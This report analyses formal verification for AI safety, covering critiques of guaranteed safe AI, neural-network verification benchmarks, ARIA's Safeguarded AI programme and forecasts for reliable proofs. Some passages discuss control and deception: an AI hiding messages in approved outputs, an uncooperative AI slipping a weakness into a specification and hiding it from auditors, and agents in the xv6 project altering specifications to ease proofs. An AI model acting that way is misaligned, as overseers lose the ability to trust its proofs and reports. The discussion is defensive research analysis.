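Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024) argues that these plans would not produce strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the 2024 proposal, answers Dickson and other critics.

**The physical world is hard to model exactly.** Dickson points out that proofs are about symbols. Engineers proved that the software on the Perseverance Mars lander was free of certain bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. If so, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%. No carmaker has a proof that its cars cannot crash, although such a proof would be enormously profitable.

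The reply is that a model can be true without being exact. The grid model's only assumption about demand is that it changes by at most 5 MW a minute, which may be true even if nobody can predict demand. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it allows everything that can happen and some things that can't. The co-author adds that monitors can detect when the world departs from the model. In a comment on Dickson's post, Martinez Suñe notes that the approach does not require a failure rate of zero.

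A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible. In the grid example, if the model has to allow for a 20 MW jump every minute and the controller can cut only 10 MW in that time, the flow can grow by 10 MW a minute and no proof of safety exists. The bound has to be wide enough to cover the jumps that really happen but narrow enough to allow a proof. Engineers can probably find such a bound for one power line. A monitor helps less with sudden events, since a 20 MW jump could overload the line before the backup acts.

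**The harms that matter are hard to specify.** Dickson's main example is a DNA synthesizer that refuses dangerous sequences. To predict exactly what a new virus does to people, scientists would have to simulate its effects on a human body over years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation may be even harder to specify, because a chatbot's developer cannot know who will read an answer or how they will use it, and even a genuine photograph can mislead out of context.

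The co-author would replace the question of harm with the narrower question of whether any protein in the virus can help it enter a human cell. If none can, the virus cannot infect people. This test would also block some useful gene therapies, and the co-author accepts that it is too hard for current technology. It would miss another danger that Dickson mentions, that someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence into a cell.

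The co-author concedes that guaranteed safe AI suits fields with well-understood science, such as power grids and supply chains, but not open-ended conversation with chatbots. That is a large concession, because the proposal is also meant for AI systems that could manipulate people. Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could build a sound overapproximation of human psychology. The co-author answered that an AI capable of manipulation should be able to affect the world only through outputs that the verifier has approved.

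A clever AI might still hide a harmful effect or a message in an approved output. The co-author suggests requiring a proof that the output is the only correct one, so that the AI can only give that output or refuse. This would work for a sorting program, since each list has one sorted version. It would not work for the grid controller without further rules, because many cuts are usually safe.

**Initial conditions are too hard to measure.** A prediction needs accurate data about the present as well as correct laws. Dickson cites a Google project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would produce about 1.4 million petabytes.

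The reply is again that bounds can replace exact values. If the meter on the power line can be wrong by 2 MW, the verifier can add 2 MW to every reading before it checks the AI's proposal, and the proof still works. This is a good answer for quantities that instruments can measure with a known error, but not for a person's beliefs or intentions, for which no such instrument exists.

**AI will help too late.** Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs but sees little sign that it will transform modelling and specification. Human experts have already spent millions of hours on the science involved, so he doubts that even human-level AI would be enough. If the plan needs superintelligence, it will be ready only after dangerous AI already exists.

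The co-author expects AI assistants to speed up modelling much as they have sped up programming. The assistants would suggest parts of a model and look for surprising consequences, and people would audit the result. Events since 2024 support both sides. Automated theorem proving has improved even faster than Dickson's critics needed for their argument, but there has been no comparable progress in modelling the physical world.

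**A proof does not guarantee that the deployed system is safe.** Anyone can check a mathematical proof, but a buyer cannot easily tell whether a machine matches the one in the proof, since it might have a manufacturing defect or a secret back door. Checking is even harder for a chatbot on a distant server. Dickson concludes that guarantees would require continuous physical inspections, which AI companies would probably resist.

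The co-author proposes cryptographic signatures that tie a proof to a particular system, together with tamper-resistant hardware. Signatures can show that a server runs a certain program, but only if the hardware reports this accurately. Somebody therefore still has to inspect the chips, but this is progress over having to check every AI system, because there are fewer chips to check.

Hatfield-Dodds makes a broader objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Even with a proof that an AI is safe in a world model, Hatfield-Dodds argues, its developers still have to show that the model matches reality, so they have "just moved" the problem "around a bit". The co-author replies that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them visible. This helps auditors, although the assumptions may still be false.

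### Proofs about neural networks

The grid verifier checks each action, not the network that proposed it. Other researchers try to prove facts about the network itself. A typical goal is to prove that no combination of small changes to an image's pixels will change a classifier's answer.

Most leading tools calculate bounds layer by layer. Suppose part of a network computes *x* − *x* for an input between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but a tool that treats the two copies of *x* as unrelated can only bound it between −1 and 1. Splitting the input range in half narrows this to between −0.5 and 0.5, and more splits narrow it further. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so tools for large networks also have to track how quantities depend on each other.

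*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the current state of the art. The competition's main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

| Task | Parameters in the network |
|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 |
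| Advising aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 |
| Classifying images with small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 |
| Choosing settings for a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 |
| Classifying images with VGG16 | 138 million |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved that the property held in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The VGG16 problems date from 2022, and none of the newer sets uses a larger network. Some of the VGG16 problems allow changes to only a single pixel, so the tools can prove less about the network than its size suggests.

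Even a small language model has a few billion parameters. One with two billion is about 14 times as large as VGG16 and 26,000 times as large as the biggest network in the vision transformer set, whose design is closer to a language model's. Researchers avoid this problem in the sentence task by having a language model turn each sentence into a list of numbers and limiting the proof to the tiny classifier that reads those numbers.

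Provable networks can also be less accurate. One network in the competition, trained to withstand fairly large changes to small images, classified 57% of the images correctly and was provably robust on only 35%.

The power grid problems involve checking whether a network's proposed settings could break the limits on lines, generators or voltages by more than a set tolerance when demand changes slightly. This is close to a safety specification. But the changes in demand do not exactly follow physical laws, so the proofs establish little about a real grid.

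AI is already speeding up this field. Over two months, Claude wrote most of Vibecheck, the tool that came second and settled 3,108 problems. But most of these tools are ordinary software with no proof kernel to check their answers, and eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

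Compact proofs use an understanding of how a network works to shorten a proof about it. The simplest proof of a network's accuracy runs it on every possible input. For a network that picks the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63, this takes about 17 million (64⁴) runs. For 20-word texts with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, it would take about 10⁹⁴. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried 102 ways of shortening such proofs on 151 tiny transformers. Shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of the network, and a more accurate understanding gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was that small errors from the parts they could not explain added up.

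Tegmark describes a different use of interpretability in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. An automated tool examined a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote a Python program that did the same thing. The verification language Dafny then proved that the program adds any two numbers correctly. The proof applies to the Python program, so it is useful only if people run that program instead of the network. Nobody has come close to doing this for a whole language model.

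### What faster proving would change

Faster proving addresses the long-standing objection that formal verification takes too much expert labour. It also makes it practical to prove a system's safety again after every update. It does less to address the other objections.

| Objection | What faster proving adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The world resists exact modelling | Proofs can use larger and more cautious models | Whether the model is true |
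| Harms are hard to specify | AI can quickly derive a specification's consequences, which may expose gaps | What people count as harm |
| Initial conditions are hard to measure | Proofs can allow for more sources of error | How large the errors are |
| AI help comes too late | The proofs arrive in time | Models and specifications may not |
| Guarantees do not transfer | Each new version can have its own proof | Whether a machine runs that version |
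| Neural networks are too large | Provers can search for shorter arguments | Whether a short argument exists |

The prospects are therefore best for systems with a short specification and a simple environment. Dalrymple and colleagues list several, including computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials and DNA synthesizers that cannot make listed pathogens. The login example is mostly a software problem. The synthesizer also needs trustworthy hardware, but its specification can be a list of forbidden sequences, which is far easier to write than a definition of harmful DNA.

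## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and its change of course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme to build what Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed. It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple's direction and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA looks for research that is unlikely to happen without its money, so the programme relied on a forecast of what AI companies would leave undone. By November 2025 Dalrymple had concluded that an important part of that forecast was wrong.

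### The 2024 plan

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed a "gatekeeper", a set of AI tools that would keep another AI system within agreed limits. For a power grid, the work would go roughly like this:

1. Experts and specially trained AI models write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what counts as safe. People review every change.
2. A training process produces a controller designed to be easy to verify.
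3. Another AI model searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification.
4. A small, verified program checks the proof. The operator uses the controller only if the proof passes.

One sample specification requires that

P(someone is harmed who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing) < 1/10,000.

A controller that does nothing always satisfies this, so the team must also specify success at the task, as Dalrymple intended. The formula does not count harm the AI prevents, so a controller that averted a deadly blackout in 1% of cases but injured someone in 0.02% would fail. Whether it should fail is a question of values. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, describes six teams from fields such as economics, law and philosophy that were to work on how specifications can reflect what society wants.

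The programme had three technical areas, each aimed at a common doubt.

| Area | The doubt | The goal |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | A tool for writing models and specifications that experts can use without being mathematicians |
| Machine learning | AI that provably meets a specification would be uncompetitive | A controller that outperforms uncertified ones in simulation and has a proven limit on risk |
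| Applications | Nobody would use such AI | An organisation running it in production |

The machine-learning area was based on the assumption that somebody had to pay for specialised AI. In a revised thesis, Dalrymple planned a single award with four objectives: AI that writes world models, AI that reasons consistently about them, AI that verifies the safety of a plan, and methods for training controllers. ARIA set aside £18 million for one non-profit to pursue all four, and first paid up to five teams to write full proposals over three and a half months. The winner would have worked in secret, because Dalrymple thought success would also make AI easier to misuse.

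The other areas started with smaller grants. ARIA funded 22 theory projects. It also offered £14.2 million for software and user interfaces (Innovate UK Business Connect, *ARIA*). ARIA planned to spend £5.4 million on a first round of application projects, in which teams would collect data and find out what users needed. According to the University of Oxford (2025), one of its teams set out to provide guarantees for AI that manages business processes. The start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains.

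Dalrymple also wanted to persuade governments and companies to wait for safer AI. In Dalrymple's model, rivals can rationally agree to wait if the delay is under 15 years and the safe path captures more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI. In an illustrative chart, people currently expect the safe path to take 30 years of research and capture 3% of that value. After a successful programme, they would expect it to take 13 years and capture 6%. The numbers are guesses, but the model shows that the plan needed an international agreement as well as working technology.

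### Why ARIA stopped the machine-learning track

Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview published on 28 November 2025. Every frontier model released in the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. The last four or five models had also exceeded expectations in tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. He now expected many of the capabilities he had planned to fund to come "online soon by default".

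When applications for the £18 million were about to close, Dalrymple told ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, that he would probably select none of the teams. The technology officer suggested stopping the selection immediately, and the chief executive agreed. Dalrymple said it had not occurred to him that he could abandon it so late.

The METR measurements supported only part of this forecast. They cover software tasks, which have a lot in common with writing proofs about programs. They are much weaker evidence of whether an AI can write an accurate model of a power grid, which was the first of the track's four objectives.

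### Why the planned applications ended too

A few months later, ARIA also cancelled the second round of cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment or operations. The first-round projects could finish, and ARIA considered extending a few of them.

ARIA's reason was that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis "that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The application projects were supposed to demonstrate a much safer way of releasing dual-use AI, which has both beneficial and dangerous uses, than a general-purpose chat service. If developers had kept their most dangerous models private, a gatekeeper could have let a grid operator benefit from one without giving anyone direct access to it. Once people can use a comparable model through an ordinary chat service, the gatekeeper no longer prevents the dangerous uses.

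This undermines the original argument for how the projects would reduce AI risk, but a grid operator could still benefit from a controller with a proven limit on failures. ARIA's second reason for cancelling the round, that cybersecurity was more urgent, is therefore important. In the November interview, Dalrymple had already suggested verifying a firewall, because power grids and air traffic control now send data over the internet instead of dedicated wires. Software projects also produce results sooner.

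### The 2026 plan

Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Ammann took over as director. Ammann set out the new thesis in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. It moves the £18 million into tools that any capable AI can use. The programme no longer relies on timely international agreement about gatekeepers, which Ammann considers less likely than before, and aims instead to make society more resilient. Only two technical areas remain, tooling and applications.

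Ammann wants a database designed for many AI agents. It would store statements and proofs as structured objects instead of text files, and would accept a theorem only with a valid proof. Each agent would work on its own copy, and the system would not have to recheck everything after a change. Prove2Me had solved some of these problems by August, when Claude's agents used it to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

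The tools would also handle certificates, which are compact evidence that may be hard to find but is easier to check. Suppose a controller halves a grid's frequency error *x* every second. The function *V*(*x*) = *x*² can then serve as a certificate, because after one second it falls to (*x*/2)² = *x*²/4. This holds for every *x*, so we know the error shrinks towards zero from any starting point without simulating every possible run. For a complicated grid, people may be unable to write down a suitable *V*, but an AI could train a neural network to serve as *V*. A checker would then have to confirm that the network's output always falls as the grid runs. The result would still depend on the model of the grid.

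As AI takes over the proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so another part of the work aims to help people audit them. Ammann wants tools that show reviewers unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and that help users who have only a partial idea of what they want to explain it. Other tools would record why an agent made each choice and watch for signs that a running system no longer matches its model.

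The scale of this auditing could be a problem. At a minute per line, reviewing a thousand projects the size of AlphaProof Code's work on Signal would take 433,000 hours, or a year's work for 217 people. Projects could share the description of the processor, which would reduce the total, but careful reading often takes longer than a minute per line.

Ammann chose cybersecurity as the first application partly because DARPA's HACMS programme had shown that verified software could withstand expert attackers. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. Ammann hopes to move on to distributed software, hardware and eventually physical systems as the tools improve.

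### Eight projects in cybersecurity

ARIA published its call for cybersecurity proposals on 20 May 2026, and applications closed on 1 July. Innovate UK Business Connect listed £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each "blue team", which builds verified software, and £2 million to £3 million for a "red team" that tries to break it. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an ARIA essay, says the teams work in eight-week sprints so that they can keep adjusting their ambitions. It also asks whether AI-assisted proof could support an effort on the scale of the repairs for the year 2000 computer bug.

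By 15 October, ARIA was presenting eight funded projects that share £22 million, an average of £2.75 million each. According to ARIA's summary, their targets include containing AI agents and protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. The summary describes the aim as proofs for production-grade software and hardware. Such systems are a harder test than the small programs in most verification benchmarks.

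Another call for blue teams opened on 4 September, with a first cut-off on 31 October and decisions due on 30 November, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. A team that starts in January 2027 will have time for six full sprints before the programme ends. The programme's leadership may also be changing. ARIA's web page listed Ammann as director in mid-October but listed no director on 23 November, without explanation.

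The published budget figures are hard to reconcile. The £14.2 million software call, the £5.4 million first round of applications, the £18 million moved into tooling and the £22 million for cybersecurity come to £59.6 million. That exceeds £59 million even without the theory projects or the six teams working on social questions. Some of these sums probably overlap, or ARIA spent less than it advertised.

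### How well the new forecast held up

Anthropic and Theorem published their proofs for 123 software libraries less than 11 months after Dalrymple's interview, so his forecast was right about proofs for software. The table compares all four objectives of the cancelled track with what AI systems and verification tools had done by December 2026.

| Objective | Closest result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
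| Write world models | In one benchmark, AI-written models of existing software agreed with the code about 46% of the time |
| Reason consistently about a model's probabilities | The large mathematical and software proofs of 2026 do not test this |
| Verify that a plan is safe | Proofs that many programs never crash, on a model of a processor |
| Train controllers that tools can verify | Tools check networks that choose power grid settings, with up to 680,000 parameters |

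Only the third row shows a clear success, and it concerns software. The case for cancelling the track was still reasonable, because an £18 million project would have had about two years to improve on models that much richer companies were replacing every few months. A smaller award for world models and verifiable controllers, the parts least likely to be developed without dedicated funding, might have been better than cancelling all four objectives.

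The programme's staged funding worked well because ARIA had paid for proposals but had not yet committed the £18 million, so it could still move the money. The theory grants were even more flexible, because Dalrymple had expected those researchers to change problems every few months if necessary. The machine-learning award was the least flexible part of the plan, with one institution, one large sum and four linked objectives.

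### What a written trigger could have changed

Dalrymple's account suggests that ARIA had no agreed condition for stopping the track. The decision came out of a conversation, after up to five teams had each spent three and a half months on their proposals. Most of that work was presumably wasted.

ARIA could have recorded a median forecast for each new frontier model and agreed to review the track after three models in a row beat their forecasts. If each forecast had an independent 50% chance of being too low, three in a row would be too low one time in eight, and five in a row one time in 32. Errors in real forecasts are correlated, so such runs are more likely than these odds suggest, but a false alarm would lead only to a review. Since four or five models had exceeded Dalrymple's expectations, this rule would have prompted a review one or two models earlier, and applicants would have known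 that cancellation was possible.

A better trigger would have tested models on the work itself. For example, ARIA could have given each new general-purpose model 20 small systems to describe formally and 20 safety properties to prove, and had experts grade the results. If a model did well on the proofs and badly on the descriptions, ARIA could have cancelled the proof half of the track and kept the other half. Such a test takes effort to write, and one written in early 2024 might have turned out too easy.

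### What ARIA gave up

The largest loss from the change of course is a test of world models. Cybersecurity avoids most of the difficulty of describing the physical world, because processors and protocols have written specifications. The programme could therefore succeed by its new standard without showing whether anyone can write a sound model of a hospital or a power grid. Ammann's thesis still includes such systems as a later goal, but the programme has only about a year left.

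ARIA also gave up control over the AI that does the work. The original plan would have kept it in a secure British institution, where a board would weigh the benefits and risks of every release. ARIA now plans to release its tools openly and hopes that AI companies will train their models on them. This could spread the tools much faster than one non-profit could, but the companies will decide which abilities to improve and who gets access to the models.

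### What the new plan assumes

Ammann lists as an open question whether to assume that frontier models "remain reasonably steerable through 2030". That is three years after the programme ends, so she presumably expects other people to keep using its tools. A proof checker can catch a bad proof from an uncooperative AI, but not a weakness that the AI deliberately leaves out while helping to write the specification, since the proof would then be valid. The auditing tools are the main defence against this, but an AI that also runs them could hide the omission from the reviewers.

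Another assumption is that specifications can capture what matters for security. Saxe (2026) argues in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs* that specifications never fully express what people want. He also argues that modern programs belong to systems spread over several organisations that do not share their code, so nobody can verify a whole system without dangerous simplifications. This is a good argument against trying to prove an entire bank or hospital network secure, but it is weaker against ARIA's projects, because they concern components and ARIA requires blue teams to state their assumptions about attackers. A verified component can still limit the damage from an unverified one, as seL4 did on the HACMS helicopter.

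The plan also depends on ARIA's projects achieving something AI companies would not do anyway. Within a month of ARIA listing the eight projects, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both published large proofs about widely used software. The reason for cancelling the machine-learning track could soon apply to some of the new projects too. ARIA's funding is easiest to justify for work that companies have less reason to do, such as paying outsiders to attack the verified software, keeping proofs up to date and getting critical infrastructure to adopt the results. The eight-week sprints give ARIA regular chances to move its teams towards that work.

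## When formalization will be reliable enough, and for what

Dalrymple's revised forecast has held up for software proofs but not yet for models of the physical world. The table shows a similar split among the other cases.

| Result | Compared with expectations | Link that limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Full marks at the 2026 Olympiad and on PutnamBench | Much earlier than most forecasts | Proof search |
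| Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days | Three years ahead of a less ambitious human project | Proof search |
| OpenAI's 722 papers | Proofs early, checks of the statements late | Faithfulness |
| Lean's acceptance of a false disproof | A setback that lasted days | Soundness of the checker |
| No-crash proofs for 123 libraries | Earlier than ARIA had planned for | Narrow specification, models of the processor and Linux |
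| Guaranteed safe AI for physical systems | No working example yet | World model and specification |

Progress beat expectations when somebody had already settled the statement to be proved, a machine could check the answer, and many agents could share the work. Faster provers helped much less when any of these conditions was not met.

A project at MIT met difficulties of both kinds. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to write the proofs that verified the kernel of xv6, a small operating system for teaching. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, compared with seL4's 8,700, and the work took 102 days. If both researchers worked full time, that is about half a person-year, while seL4 took 20. But their theorem does not guarantee that programs keep making progress, or that each program's data stays secret from other programs.

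The remaining difficulties were mostly in the model and the theorem statements. The official model of a RISC-V processor had a bug that let one core restore a memory mapping that another core had just removed. The tool that translates this model into Lean sometimes got the meaning of "and" and "or" wrong. A theorem about surviving power failures was vacuous because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the disk. An agent had noted this in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether all the work was finished. Earlier, agents had sometimes changed a function's specification to make the proof easier. Putting specifications and proofs in separate files made it clearer to the agents what they could change.

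### What counts as reliable enough

A team must be able to get a proof when it needs one, and the proof must rarely mislead. For the estimates below, formalization is reliable enough for a use when two conditions hold:

- A competent team outside the leading AI companies can get proofs for at least four in five of the systems it tries, within three months each.
- An accepted proof has at most a 2% chance of misleading.

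These thresholds are arbitrary, but a forecast needs some, and 2% is lenient by the standards of safety engineering. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, has four levels. At the highest, a function in continuous use must have less than a 10⁻⁸ chance of a dangerous failure per hour, or about one failure in 11,400 years. A function used only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, must fail on fewer than one in 10,000 demands. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains that the limit for occasional functions depends on how often they are needed and what accident rate is tolerable. If a dangerous overload happens once a year and one accident in 10,000 years is tolerable, the shutdown may fail once in 10,000 demands.

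Testing alone can almost never demonstrate such rates. By the 3/*n* rule from the discussion of Lean's kernel, 95% confidence in a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour requires 300 million hours without a failure.

A proof does not supply a failure rate either, because it concerns correctness, which a program either has or lacks. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, connects the two with an idea from the reliability researcher Bev Littlewood, that software may be "possibly perfect". As Rushby explains in lecture slides, a bug causes a failure every time the right circumstances arise, so the chance lies in how often they arise. Perfect software never fails, so

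P(failure per hour) = P(imperfect) × P(failure per hour if imperfect).

With a 2% chance of imperfection, the total failure rate stays below 10⁻⁸ per hour only if an imperfect version would fail less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour. Showing that takes about 6 million hours of testing, which a thousand machines could complete in eight months. The proof cuts the required testing fiftyfold, but the team still has to do the rest. The total is also an average over two very different cases, one in which the system has no flaw and one in which every copy has it.

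A proof is more useful when it covers a simple backup. Suppose a complex controller fails on one demand in 1,000, and its verified backup has a 2% chance of being imperfect. If the backup's flaws are unrelated to the controller's failures, they fail together on at most 0.001 × 0.02 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ of demands. That meets the highest level for occasional functions, which neither part would meet alone.

### What aviation regulators ask, and how long they took

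Rushby gives a typical requirement for flight control as a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour. The aviation software standard, DO-178C, does not try to measure such a rate for software. It lists activities that a manufacturer must carry out and document. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, describe its supplement on formal methods, DO-333, which lets proofs replace some of the tests. In return, the manufacturer has to do four things:

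1. Verify every requirement, and justify every assumption behind the proofs, such as the range of values a sensor can send.
2. Show that the requirements specify an output for all input conditions.
3. Show that no output depends on an input it should not depend on.
4. Look for code that no requirement calls for.

People still check for missing requirements partly by hand, because formal methods cannot detect them all. For parts of the software on the A380, A350 and A400M, Airbus has replaced tests of individual functions with proofs. This reduced the total effort, mainly by making maintenance easier, but Airbus still tests whether the functions work together.

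Airbus began moving these methods from research to its operational teams in 2001, and at first needed the authorities to approve their use as an exception. The industry started revising the standard in 2005 and issued the new version in late 2011, according to the summary of *Testing or Formal Verification*. Even then, NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* predicted that manufacturers would need more guidance. From 2014 to 2016, NASA funded a study of how to qualify formal methods tools for certification, because these tools had rarely been through that process.

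General acceptance therefore took about ten years, though one determined manufacturer could start much sooner. AI may shorten the technical part, but a regulator also has to trust a proof that someone else produced.

### How often an accepted proof would mislead

Three errors can make an accepted proof misleading. Let *s* be the chance that the statement does not say what people meant, *c* the chance that the checker accepted a false proof, and *m* the chance that the model of the hardware or surroundings is wrong in a way that matters. If the errors are independent,

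P(the proof misleads) = 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*)(1 − *m*).

If they are not independent, the answer is still at least the largest of the three chances and at most their sum. The values in the next table are guesses, guided by the cases above, for a careful team working today that already has a proof.

| Use | *s* | *c* | *m* | Proof misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded no-crash property | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 1.2% |
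| Security component, reviewed specification | 3% | 0.1% | 2% | 5.0% |
| The same, with an AI-written specification that people spot-check | 15% | 0.1% | 2% | 16.8% |
| Physical system with a world model | 5% | 0.1% | 20% | 24.1% |
| Behaviour of a frontier AI model | 50% | 0.1% | 50% | 75.0% |

The checker again adds little to the total. For the reviewed security component, halving *s* would reduce the total from 5.0% to 3.6%. To reach the 2% threshold, the team would have to cut both *s* and *m* to about 1%. For the physical system, even a perfect specification would leave the total at 20%.

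A value of 3% for *s* assumes better review than most formal statements have had. Min and colleagues report that other researchers corrected 118 of the 371 problems in ProofNet (31.8%) and at least 58 of the 672 in PutnamBench (8.6%). Automatic checks cannot yet replace the reviewers. One of the best tools for deciding whether two formal statements are equivalent is right about 98% of the pairs it labels equivalent, but it identifies only 48% of all equivalent pairs.

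Spot checks do little to ensure that a whole specification is correct. Suppose an AI writes a specification with 100 clauses and independently has a 1% chance of getting each one wrong. The chance that all are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If a person reads ten clauses and corrects any errors, the chance rises only to 0.99⁹⁰, or 40%. Spot checks are more useful for measuring an AI's error rate across many projects. If people check about 300 clauses and find no errors, they can be 95% confident, by the 3/*n* rule, that the rate is below 1%.

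### Dates for five uses

The dates below are this report's estimates, made on 5 December 2026. Each range should have an 80% chance of containing the true date. The last column adds time for users or regulators to accept the proofs: about one year for ordinary software, three or four for security products, and five for physical infrastructure.

| Use | Median | 80% range | Median for accepted use |
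|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded no-crash properties | mid-2027 | early 2027 to end of 2028 | 2028 |
| Full correctness of security components with reviewed specifications | mid-2028 | mid-2027 to 2032 | 2031 |
| Specifications that AI writes and people only spot-check | 2031 | 2028 to 2040 | 2035 |
| Physical systems with a world model | 2033 | 2029 to 2045 | 2038 |
| Behaviour of a frontier AI model | 2050 | 2034 to never | no estimate |

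**Bounded no-crash properties.** This estimate covers single-threaded libraries on ordinary x86 or ARM processors, with inputs of limited size. The evidence is Claude's 239 theorems for RISC-V, Zellic's proof about one x86 program and Google DeepMind's proofs for ARM. The chance of a misleading proof is probably low enough already. But there is no evidence yet that outside teams can get such proofs for most libraries they choose, since Anthropic's 239 theorems are only the successes. A success rate above 80% on a random sample of libraries would bring the median forward to early 2027, and a rate below 50% would push it into 2028.

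**Full correctness of security components.** A full correctness proof has to rule out wrong answers and leaked secrets as well as crashes. Google DeepMind's work on Signal and the proof for xv6 suggest that AI can already handle proofs of the necessary size. The xv6 proof has about 183 lines per processor instruction, five to six times as many as a typical no-crash proof.

The specifications are less mature. Gunton, writing on an Ethereum Foundation site, examines the Lean verification of the core of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The verification established strong security properties for parts of the system, but it had known limitations, and reviewers later found more gaps. Searching for such gaps may come to take little effort, since the simplest methods worked best when Anthropic compared four ways of using language models to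 find logic bugs. If ARIA's red team attacks several verified components and fails to break them, the median should move to early 2028. If it repeatedly breaks them through missing requirements, 2030 would be more realistic.

**AI-written specifications with spot checks.** Claude Code's specifications on the CLEVER benchmark scored between 81% and 99%, depending on who or what judged them, and those tasks were small. The vacuous theorem in the xv6 project shows that a serious error can survive close human involvement. But experts were satisfied with Axiom's formalization of a huge algebra textbook, so AI can be faithful to a detailed source. The median forecast would move to 2029 if independent experts, judging blind, accepted at least 98 of 100 AI-written specifications for unfamiliar programs. It would move to a later date if models kept improving at proofs for another two years but their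 scores on such a test did not improve.

**Physical systems with a world model.** This estimate is for narrow systems such as a single electrical substation, not a national grid. Tools can already check neural networks that choose grid settings, but nobody has shown that the models behind such checks are right 98% of the time. AI cannot speed up the collection of some of the evidence needed to show this. To be 95% confident that demand exceeds an assumed limit less than once in ten years, an operator needs 30 years of records without a case, or three years from each of ten similar and independent sites. Good existing records would greatly shorten the wait. If a utility ran a verified controller for a year and monitors detected no violation of the model, the median would move earlier, to about 2031. A serious accident that the model had treated as impossible would move it later.

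**The behaviour of a frontier AI model.** The property to prove is that the model itself will not cause serious harm in open-ended use. A proof about a gatekeeper that checks a model's outputs belongs under one of the earlier uses. The largest network in the 2026 verification competition had 138 million parameters, and the proofs covered tiny changes to images. Nobody has a formal definition of harm that would cover a conversation. The estimate includes a 35% chance that nobody ever produces such a proof. The range starts in 2034 because AI is taking over much of AI research and could find methods that people have missed. A proof of a useful property for a language model with a billion parameters would make the median several years earlier.

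### Checking the dates against METR's time horizons

METR measures AI progress with time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours.

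Suppose an expert would need 1,000 hours to prove a typical security component correct. Getting from 27 hours to 1,000 takes log₂(1,000/27) = 5.2 doublings, or 19 months, which gives June 2028 and agrees with the median above. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10%. An error of that size in the horizon would move the date by only about four months.

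The check is probably too cautious for proofs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour problems do not count as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could share them. Large proofs can often be split up this way, which is how agents have already finished projects far longer than 27 hours.

A single new measurement is a poor reason to move any of these dates. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. The 95% confidence interval for the March measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range equivalent to 13 months of progress at the current rate. The November figure was 27 hours, close to the January forecast, although METR had added harder tasks by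 then.

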